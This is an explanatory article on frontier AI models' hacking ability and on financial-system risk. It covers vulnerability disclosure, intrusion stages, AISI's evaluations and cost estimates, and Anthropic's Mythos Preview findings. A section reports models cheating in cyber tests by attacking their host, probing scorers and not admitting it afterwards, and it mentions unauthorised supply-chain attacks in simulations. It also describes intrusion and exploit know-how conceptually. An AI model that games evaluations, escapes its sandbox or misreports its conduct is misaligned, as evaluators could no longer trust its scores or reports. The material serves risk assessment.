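# Hacking ability in advanced AI models and the concern it raises for governments and financial markets

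## Background: software flaws, AI agents and financial infrastructure

The hacking ability of an AI model is its capacity to find flaws in software, turn them into working attacks, and carry out an intrusion into a computer network from first entry to theft or damage. Until recently this work took skilled people a lot of time. The most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models (the best of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families), can now do much of it with little human help. Banks rely heavily on software, much of it written by outsiders, and since the spring of 2026 finance ministries, central banks and bank executives have treated the models' hacking ability as a possible danger to the financial system.

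### The life of one flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that an attacker could use. An exploit is the working code or procedure that uses the vulnerability to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's commands on somebody else's server. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes extra skill, sometimes a lot of it.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports of software flaws between finders and makers since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides a flaw's life into six phases: discovery, a report to the maker, validation, a fix, publication, and installation of the fix on the machines that run the software. A flaw in React, a free library that many websites use to build their pages, went through all six in the winter of 2025.

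Newer versions of React let a visitor's browser call a function on the website's server. React packs the call into a web request, then unpacks it on the server and runs the function. The React Team's *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) describes a mistake in the unpacking. An attacker could send a specially built request, without logging in, that made the server run the attacker's code.

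Lachlan Davidson found the mistake and reported it privately on 29 November 2025 through Meta's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A less scrupulous finder could sell such a flaw instead. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) describes a black market in zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

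Meta's researchers confirmed the React flaw a day after the report. By 1 December the React team had a fix, and it spent the next two days helping hosting companies and other open-source projects test it and put up temporary defences. On 3 December the team published the fix and announced the flaw together. The *CERT Guide to CVD*, from CERT/CC, calls this coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It is done this way because news of a flaw helps attackers most while users have no fix.

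Once a software maker has published a fix, it can do little more. The React team could not install the fix on other people's servers. Other software had inherited the flaw by building on React's code. Next.js, a popular toolkit for websites, needed seven patched versions, one for each release line then affected. A company could therefore be exposed through a component it had never chosen. The React team also warned that some sites were at risk even if they had never set up a function for browsers to call.

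Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* dates the first probing and attack attempts to within hours of the announcement of the flaw, nicknamed React2Shell. By 11 December Cloudflare, which filters web traffic for a large number of sites, had counted 582 million requests that matched its rules for the flaw. Many of these carried the names of security scanners, so the total is not a count of attacks. The React team had held back the technical details, which gave defenders perhaps an extra day. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, dates the first real public exploit to around 30 hours after disclosure. React's code is open, so anyone could compare the fixed version with the old one and see what had changed.

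JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response team, reconstructs the attacks on one server that still had the flaw. On 5 December someone installed a program that mines cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. Over the next two days intruders added several backdoors (hidden ways to get back in), and on the evening of 7 December someone replaced the website with a notice in four languages that it needed patching. The owner found out that night because a user complained. By then a patch would have fixed the original flaw but left the backdoors in place, so JPCERT/CC advises checking for a break-in as well as patching.

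Attackers can also exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) announced fixes on 21 October 2026 for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Moses reported on Amazon's security blog that a network of decoy sensors had recorded one attempt to exploit them on 17 October. Word of the flaws had leaked before the fixes were ready. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), a notice from the EU institutions' security team, had no technical details to offer, but it advised organisations to prepare for patching and to consider taking exposed applications off the public internet in the meantime.

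*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass attacks began shortly after the PHP patches came out, and that many servers were running outdated versions of the language. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators on release day had to find out whether they ran PHP anywhere and who supplied their copy, and then check that the update had worked.

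The patch window is the time between a flaw becoming known or fixable and attackers being able to use it. For React it lasted a day or so at most, and for PHP it had closed before the patch arrived. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) argues that frontier models are shortening the window further.

### Catalogue numbers and severity scores

The React flaw's formal name is CVE-2025-55182. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each flaw its own number so that software makers and banks can be sure they mean the same one. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the catalogue dates from 1999. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains it with sponsorship from the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

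Anyone who wants a CVE number for a software flaw applies to MITRE or another organisation authorised to issue them. A description is then added that gives the type of flaw, the product's maker and the affected code. A number can be reserved until the details are final, and a maker can dispute an entry. MITRE and the other issuers do not help with patching.

The NVD then adds detail to the entries it considers most important, including a score if the entry lacks one. Scores under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) run from 0 to 10. Aldasoro and colleagues explain that a flaw scores close to 10 if an attacker can use it with little effort and no privileged access, and could do serious harm with it. The React flaw met all these conditions and scored 10.0; the PHP flaws scored 9.2. In the bands the NVD uses for current versions of CVSS, scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium,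 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

These base scores rate the flaw itself. They don't account for whether anybody is exploiting it or what the affected machine does. CISA keeps a separate list of flaws known to have been exploited. A medium flaw in a payment server may deserve attention before a critical one on an empty test machine. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that the number of published CVEs grows with the software industry and the security research community, so a rising count doesn't by itself measure what AI can do.

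### The stages of an intrusion

An exploit usually gets an attacker onto one machine, and the valuable things tend to be somewhere else. Security teams describe the rest of the journey with a framework called ATT&CK, which MITRE built from observations of real attacks. It has 14 stages, or "tactics", and Crisanto and colleagues explain each of them in roughly these terms:

| Stage | What the intruder does |
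|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information on the target's staff, suppliers, networks and exposed services |
| Resource development | Prepares malicious code, deceptive messages and servers to attack from |
| Initial access | Gets in, for instance by a deceptive email (phishing) or a flaw in a public-facing program |
| Execution | Runs malicious code on the target's machine |
| Persistence | Secures access that survives restarts and changed passwords |
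| Privilege escalation | Gains higher permissions on the system |
| Defence impairment | Switches off or degrades security tools |
| Credential access | Steals account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Maps the internal network, its users, databases and applications |
| Lateral movement | Moves from the first machine to others |
| Collection | Gathers the data worth taking |
| Command and control | Keeps a channel open for steering the compromised machines |
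| Exfiltration | Copies the data out |
| Impact | Alters, interrupts or destroys systems and data, for instance by encrypting files for ransom |

Real intruders skip stages, repeat them and take them out of order. On the Japanese server, a single flaw let intruders both get in and run code. One intruder then set a remote-access tool to start every hour (persistence, and command and control). The impact was the cryptocurrency mining and the defaced page. JPCERT/CC's account does not describe any intruder moving on to a second machine.

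The middle rows of the table matter more in a company network. Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, are especially useful to an intruder because someone who logs in with an employee's password needs no exploit and looks much like the employee. Intruders usually steal a password, see what it opens, find another password there, and repeat the process.

### Why the work suits an AI agent

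A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can plan, act and react to results by itself. The model writes a command, a surrounding program executes it, and the output goes back to the model as text, which it uses to write the next command. Developers measure this usage in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads or writes, and the loop can run for as long as someone pays for them.

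Aldasoro and colleagues give two reasons why hacking fits this loop unusually well. First, an intrusion follows a structured sequence, and every stage produces machine-readable output, such as error messages, system logs, code and lists of known flaws. Second, each step succeeds or fails quickly and visibly. A guessed password either opens the account or doesn't. If an exploit crashes, the error message often contains a clue to the cause, and the agent can try a variant a few seconds later. A business strategy, by contrast, may take years to produce results, and people will still disagree about whether it worked.

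Quick feedback lets an agent correct itself during an attack. It also helps models improve fastest in training, because they can learn from a clear success or failure. Aldasoro and colleagues see the turning point as when a model can reliably link the steps of an attack and adapt them to a new target with little human oversight, which is a much bigger step than finding a single exploit.

The argument holds better for some stages than for others. Crisanto and colleagues note that attackers also have to choose worthwhile targets, keep their access and avoid detection. Attackers get poor feedback on whether they have been detected, because a security team that notices an intruder has no reason to let the intruder know.

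The same properties make hacking ability fairly easy to test. In a capture-the-flag task, a tester plants a flaw in a program and hides a string of characters behind it; the model passes if it exploits the flaw and retrieves the string. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt a multi-step attack. Some evaluators also report a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a time horizon of two hours at 80% would complete about four in five tasks that take an expert two hours.

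### The same skill for attack and defence

Almost everything above is useful to defenders. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same work whether the finder then reports it or attacks with it. After the React announcement, Davidson praised scanners that detect unpatched Next.js sites. A company can use such a scanner to find machines it forgot to patch, and an intruder can use one to find sites to attack.

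Aldasoro and colleagues doubt that skill at finding software flaws helps attackers and defenders equally. A defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in, so easier searching can favour attackers even if both sides adopt the same models at the same pace. However, a software maker that finds a flaw first can fix it for every user with one patch, but this advantage depends on how quickly users install it.

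Dual use also makes it hard to block only the harmful requests. A request to find flaws in a program reads much the same whether it comes from the program's maker or a thief. AI companies rely on safeguards, which include training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and checking who holds each account. These work only while the company controls access. Anyone can download the parameters of open-weight models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and run the models privately. Crisanto and colleagues point out that users can then reverse the refusal training, and that no one can monitor what they do.

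### What a bank payment depends on

Suppose a tenant uses a phone to pay 900 euros in rent to a landlord who uses another bank. The tenant's banking app runs on Apple's or Google's operating system and contacts the bank's servers. Those servers contain open-source components of the same general kind as React and PHP, and may well be in a data centre owned by a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. The bank checks the login and the balance and screens the payment for fraud, often with an outside supplier's software. It then deducts 900 euros from the tenant's account, which changes its own records but not yet those of the landlord's bank.

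Next the bank sends a message to a clearing system, which works out what the banks owe one another. If customers of Bank A have sent 100 million euros to customers of Bank B, and 80 million has gone the other way, then A owes B 20 million. Settlement is the payment of this debt. Both banks hold accounts at the central bank, which moves 20 million from A's account to B's. The landlord's bank adds 900 euros to the landlord's balance. Some systems settle every payment separately instead of offsetting them against one another first.

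Financial market infrastructure is the set of payment, clearing, settlement and trading systems that financial firms share. Even a bank with excellent security may be unable to pay anyone if the settlement system stops, and there is often no alternative. Banks also often use the same cloud providers and software, so one flaw in a popular component can expose many banks to attack at once. This shared dependence raises concern about systemic risk, which is the risk that a disruption impairs the whole financial system and not only the firm it first hits, for instance because banks that haven't received their money can't pass it on.

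Shared software also weakens the incentive to look for flaws. A bank that finds one in a common component pays for the search, while every other user benefits, so Aldasoro and colleagues expect firms to search too little. Patching is also difficult, because a payment system that runs day and night has no quiet period for a restart, and a faulty patch can itself cause an outage. Supervisors therefore ask about prevention and also about operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep critical services running, or restore them quickly, during a disruption.

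### The official bodies

Five public institutions do much of the testing, research and warning in this field.

- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, hacking among them.
- The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, mainly from the G20 countries, to watch for threats to the world's financial system and agree on recommendations, which have no legal force.
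- The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel belongs to the world's central banks and serves as their bank, research centre and meeting place; its staff wrote both *A Mythos moment?* and *When machines attack*, in their own names.
- The International Monetary Fund (IMF), to which nearly every country belongs, lends to governments in difficulty and examines the health of national financial systems.
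- The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for systemic risk in the European Union and can issue warnings and recommendations, but it can't compel anyone to follow them.

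## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability

Since 2023, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well AI models can hack. Both BIS papers rely on its figures. AISI began by questioning chatbots and moved to harder tests as the models improved. It now uses two main kinds of test. One is a set of short puzzles that each require a particular skill. The other is a simulated computer network that the model has to attack from start to finish.

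### The puzzles

AISI's suite consists of capture-the-flag puzzles. Aldasoro and colleagues count 95 of them, and by July 2026 there were 96. Some require reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Others involve attacking a website or breaking weak encryption.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four tiers of tasks, based on the human experience they call for. A "technical non-expert" task suits somebody like a data analyst, who is used to computers but knows little about security. An apprentice task requires roughly one to three years of security experience, a practitioner task three to ten, and an expert task more than ten. A 70-task version of the suite, which AISI uses for comparisons with older models, has 25 apprentice tasks and only 8 expert ones.

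AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from giving recent models five attempts at each task. They could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt in the two easier tiers and up to 50 million in the two harder ones. A model's score in a tier is the average share of attempts that succeed.

### The simulated networks

Hacking puzzles leave out much of what makes a real intrusion hard, such as having to carry out dozens of connected steps and remember what each one revealed. AISI built two cyber ranges to test whether models can do this.

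"The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts on the network with no passwords. It has to explore the network, steal passwords from web browsers and password databases, break into a web application and gain higher permissions, then copy data out of a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, while Crisanto and colleagues give a range of 14 to 20 hours.

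"Cooling Tower" simulates a power plant. The model has to get from the ordinary office network into the computers that run the machinery, then send commands that disrupt the cooling. This range has only seven steps, but Crisanto and colleagues estimate that a human would need about 15 hours to complete them. That is a little over two hours a step, compared with less than 40 minutes a step in The Last Ones.

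AISI normally gives a leading model ten attempts at a range, with 100 million tokens for each. It counts how many steps the model completes and how many attempts reach the end. These two measures can diverge because small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. If a model has a 96% chance of completing each of 32 independent steps, it will finish about 27% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish about 72%. This is only a rough picture, since real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often retry, but it explains how a modest improvement can look like a sudden jump in completed attacks.

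### From apprentice tasks to a full takeover

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks in late 2023 and in about half two years later. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. Models still mostly failed at long attacks in 2025. On one cyber range, they increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the other two.

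Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In AISI's first tests, it succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert tasks. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview completed three of its ten runs, which was new, and this makes its average of 22 steps a little misleading. The three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 usually managed.

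Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April with similar results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training). This version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

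The two checkpoints caused much confusion, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Some of the first tests used an early internal version that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a stronger version in April. People who said that GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview were right about the early version, which was the one they had figures for.

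Other figures also differ between accounts. AISI's first post about Mythos Preview gave the 73% on expert tasks, but both BIS papers give 68.6%, alongside 71.4% for GPT-5.5. The lower figure for Mythos Preview appears in AISI's comparison of the two models at the end of April, so AISI had probably rerun or rescored some tasks by then. The difference hardly matters, because even with a hundred independent attempts, a score near 70% would be uncertain by about nine points either way. For the same reason, GPT-5.5's higher score doesn't show that it is the better hacker.

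AISI's May post puts the number of times GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones at 3 in 10 attempts instead of 2. Crisanto and colleagues attribute those 3 completions to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to be more permissive with legitimate security work, but AISI attributes them to the ordinary GPT-5.5.

By July 2026, the best models could usually complete the range. Four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published that month by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open-weight release, completed it once. The blogger onyxdigital, in *It was in the system card*, quotes AISI's finding that an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts.

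| Model | Results published | The Last Ones completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Claude Opus 5, early checkpoint | July 2026 | 8 of 10 | 49–94% |

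The last column is there because ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate (the share a model would complete over thousands of attempts) of roughly 11% to 60%, and six in ten with 31% to 83%. These ranges are Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four. The result on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the later version really is better, but 3 and 6 successes aren't enough to show that its ability doubled.

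### The price of a completed attack

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that an attack using 100 million tokens on Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000. That is the price of one attempt, and an attacker has to pay for the failures too. The security company Irregular has proposed a measure called cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI explains the measure in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

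Ten attempts at the BIS price cost $50,000–100,000. Each completed attack therefore costs about $17,000–33,000 with three successes, or about $8,000–17,000 with six. The small sample also makes these costs uncertain. If the early checkpoint's true success rate was only 11%, a completed attack could cost over $90,000.

These figures may be far too high, though. AISI reports that a 100-million-token run on one of its ranges cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Aldasoro and colleagues put the price of the later Opus 4.8 at about a fifth of Mythos Preview's, which would make a run of the same size cost $1,000–2,000. That is 12 to 24 times AISI's figure for the older models.

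The most likely reason is that an agent sends the model its whole history at every step, and AI companies usually charge much less for text that the model has just processed. The BIS estimate for Mythos Preview works out to $50–100 per million tokens, while AISI's figure for Opus works out to 85 cents. If Mythos Preview costs five times as much as those Opus models, AISI's figure implies about $425 per attempt and $700–1,400 per completed attack.

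If a human expert charged $150 an hour, twenty hours of work would cost $3,000. On the BIS estimate, the model is roughly three to eleven times more expensive than the expert, and on AISI's it costs less than half as much. AISI's figure deserves more weight because it comes from runs that AISI carried out. Aldasoro and colleagues don't consider even their own figure prohibitive, and they expect costs to fall.

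### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also uses the puzzle scores to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, which AISI measured for over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate for the rest. It then runs each model with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and fits a curve relating success to task length, from which it reads the horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

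To measure progress, AISI takes the best models at each date and fits an exponential trend to their horizons. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months.

The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year if the doubling time is 8 months, and about 5.9-fold if it is 4.7 months. If a model has a 16-minute horizon, its successor a year later would have a horizon of 45 minutes at the slower rate or about an hour and a half at the faster one. After two years, the horizon would have grown 8-fold at the slower rate and 34-fold at the faster one.

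The estimate changed partly because the newer one covers a later period. The chart behind the original estimate of 8 months, which AISI called an upper bound on the doubling time, starts in early 2023. The newer estimate starts in late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The new figure doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering tasks over a similar period.

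Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. It is hard to determine how much better, because both scored near the maximum. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. A benchmark in this state is called saturated, and it can't separate the best models or measure what they could do on harder tasks. AISI says it is too early to tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

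### What a token limit hides

AISI capped the models at 2.5 million tokens, knowing that the limit would cause some failures. It wanted to compare models on equal terms over several years, and without the cap the newest ones succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports what happened when the institute raised the limit on how many tokens an agent could use. The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a human would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and running out of tokens looks like a lack of ability. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's puzzles only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million.

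For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate warrants some caution because it relies on extending the fitted curve beyond the longest task, which AISI put at 12 hours in May.

Newer models also make better use of extra tokens than older ones do, so progress looks faster when models are given more tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the slower trend were still one doubling every 4.7 months, the steeper one would double every 2.9 months, or grow about 17-fold in a year. This is an illustration, not an AISI estimate, but it suggests that the well-known figure of 4.7 months is conservative.

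In AISI's puzzles, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. An agent that spends 50 million tokens on a real network takes more actions that someone might notice, but nobody was watching in AISI's tests.

Better software around the model can have a similar effect to a larger token budget. In 2025 AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave one model. The improved agent needed about 13% as many tokens to reach the same score.

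### Flaws in real software

AISI's puzzles contain planted flaws, whereas ExploitGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley and several other institutions, uses 898 flaws from real software. The flaws, all now patched, come from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system that most servers run), V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code), and a range of open-source programs.

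*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which a model receives the source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. The model then has two hours to write an exploit that runs forbidden code on a target machine and retrieves a flag. A second model checks that the exploit used the intended flaw rather than an easier one.

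Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, succeeded on 15. This rise over two months is better evidence of a jump in ability than any result from the puzzle suite, because the models were far from the maximum score on this test.

The 17% figure may understate what Mythos Preview can do. Some of the flaws probably can't be exploited in this way. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that 60–70% can. If the true share is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws and GPT-5.5 about 21%. Mythos Preview also captured 69 more flags through flaws other than the intended one, which the benchmark doesn't count even though they would be just as useful to an attacker.

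However, the main ExploitGym results come from tests with common protections switched off. A smaller benchmark, ExploitBench, leaves V8's protections on. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of that benchmark's 41 flaws in at least one of several tries. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the trials of its own models on both benchmarks, but ExploitBench's developers checked the results and transcripts from the trials on their benchmark.

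Both benchmarks start by giving the model information about the flaw, so they measure its ability to exploit flaws but not to find them. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that the best models hadn't already saturated. Epoch AI therefore considers Mythos Preview a clear leap in writing exploits, but is less sure about its progress in finding flaws, which earlier models already did well.

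### No guards on duty

The most serious limitation of AISI's ranges is that nobody defends them. No security team watches for intruders, no software blocks suspicious programs, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The models also start inside the network, and the ranges' builders made sure that a path to the goal existed. A real company network has far more machines and users to search through.

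AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access, but that the tests can't show whether it could attack a well-defended one. That seems right, because a large bank employs people to watch its network around the clock, and they would have many chances to notice an agent trying one password after another. But a bank also depends on suppliers, and some of them may have networks more like The Last Ones. AISI is now working on test ranges with active defenders.

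### Models that break the rules of the test

A model being tested for hacking ability may hack the test itself. In July 2026 AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which analyses how often models cheat in AISI's own cyber tests. It defines cheating as any action that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked the computer they were running on, or probed the scoring software to see whether it would leak the flag.

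Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't cheat more often. AISI used another AI model to find the attempts in the records. That model can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher.

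In one case AISI had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept working on it, and eventually tried to get into AISI's testing systems by running code on an outside internet service. The attempt set off a security alert, but it failed and did no damage. A week after the analysis came out, AISI discovered a worse incident, in which agents in another cyber test had acted against real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

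Asking a model whether it had cheated didn't work well. Models often didn't admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, because it often didn't mention the shortcut.

Successful cheating would inflate a model's score, so AISI has people read the records behind every capability result it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, they have missed no successful cheating, so there is no particular reason to suspect that cheating inflated the scores above. But the checking takes time, and it will get harder if models learn to hide their shortcuts better. Cheating has already significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

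### Models released since September 2026

The Last Ones is now of little use for ranking the best models, because once a model completes 8 of 10 attempts, its successor can score only slightly higher. The most informative recent results therefore come from harder tests.

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that uses real systems instead of specially built ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the start of the summer, had solved 34, or 15%. The 226 challenges are a bigger sample than ten runs on a range, and the 140 still unsolved leave room to measure the next model.

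Anthropic's newer models have improved too. In the system card (the safety document released with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on ExploitGym and ExploitBench. An early checkpoint of Opus 5 had completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts.

On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on.

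OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for hacking ability, the first of its models to reach that level. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the rating means that with suitable tools and access the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across several well-protected systems, without a person directing each step. AISI's ranges could not have supported a claim about well-protected systems. This claim rests on OpenAI's judgement of its own model, but OpenAI had little commercial reason to overstate the rating, which obliged it to put tighter restrictions on a product it wanted to sell.

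## Claude Mythos Preview: what its maker found in April 2026

Anthropic had made a similar judgement five months earlier about one of its own models, Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public, largely because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the month of experiments behind that decision. Anthropic tested the model on software that people use, rather than on planted flaws as AISI did.

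### The method

Researchers put a program and its source code in a container, an environment sealed off from the internet and other systems. They started an agent there and gave it a paragraph that amounted to "please find a security vulnerability". The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. It then either reported that it had found nothing or wrote a bug report with a demonstration of the problem.

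Agents with identical instructions tend to find the same flaws, so Anthropic had each one focus on a different file. Mythos Preview first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet would get a 5. The agents started with the highest-rated files and worked down. Finally, another copy of the model read each bug report and judged whether the flaw was real and interesting. This filtered out reports of flaws that were technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

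Nobody steered the agents while they worked, but people chose the projects and built the software around the model (the "scaffold"). Contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the programs' maintainers.

### Why unknown flaws make a better test

Mythos Preview had scored close to the maximum on Anthropic's older benchmarks. Tests built on known flaws can also mislead, because a model may have read about the flaws during training. When Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. Searching for unknown flaws avoids this problem, because the model can't have memorised them. It also lets the software's developers fix whatever the model finds.

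The drawback is that nobody knows beforehand which vulnerabilities the files contain. If an agent finds nothing in a file, nobody can tell whether it missed something, so the search doesn't produce a success rate like AISI's.

False alarms are easier to rule out, at least for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. A standard tool detects these errors as they happen. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real. This reliable detection is one reason Anthropic concentrated on memory errors. It also reported many logic flaws, such as ways to log in without a password, but no tool can confirm those as reliably.

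### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls and routers. The flaw combines two mistakes that each look harmless. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it.

When computers exchange data over the internet, they number the bytes, and the receiver reports to the sender which ones have arrived. If some are missing, the receiver can report that it has later data but not the part before it. When OpenBSD is the sender, it keeps a list of these gaps so it can resend the missing data.

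One mistake was that OpenBSD checked the end of each reported stretch but not the start. This doesn't normally matter, because a stretch that starts too early only covers data that has already arrived.

The other mistake was in the code that updates the list. If a single report closed the only gap and also revealed a new one, the code would delete the only entry on the list and then try to attach the new entry to it, which would crash the machine. This seemed impossible, because the report would have to start at a number that was both before the old gap and after all the data received so far.

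But the byte numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock. One o'clock comes shortly after 12, but if two times are about six hours apart, either could be the earlier one. Similarly, OpenBSD compared byte numbers incorrectly when they were about half the full range apart. Ordinary traffic never contains numbers that far apart, but the missing check on the start let an attacker send such a number, which the code treated as both before the gap and after the data. An attacker could use this to crash an OpenBSD machine remotely, but not to take it over.

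A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. If several dozen means about 50, each finding cost around $400. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic could not have known in advance which run would find it.

### From flaws to working attacks

Opus 4.6 could already find flaws. It was much worse at exploiting them, and this is where Mythos Preview differed most.

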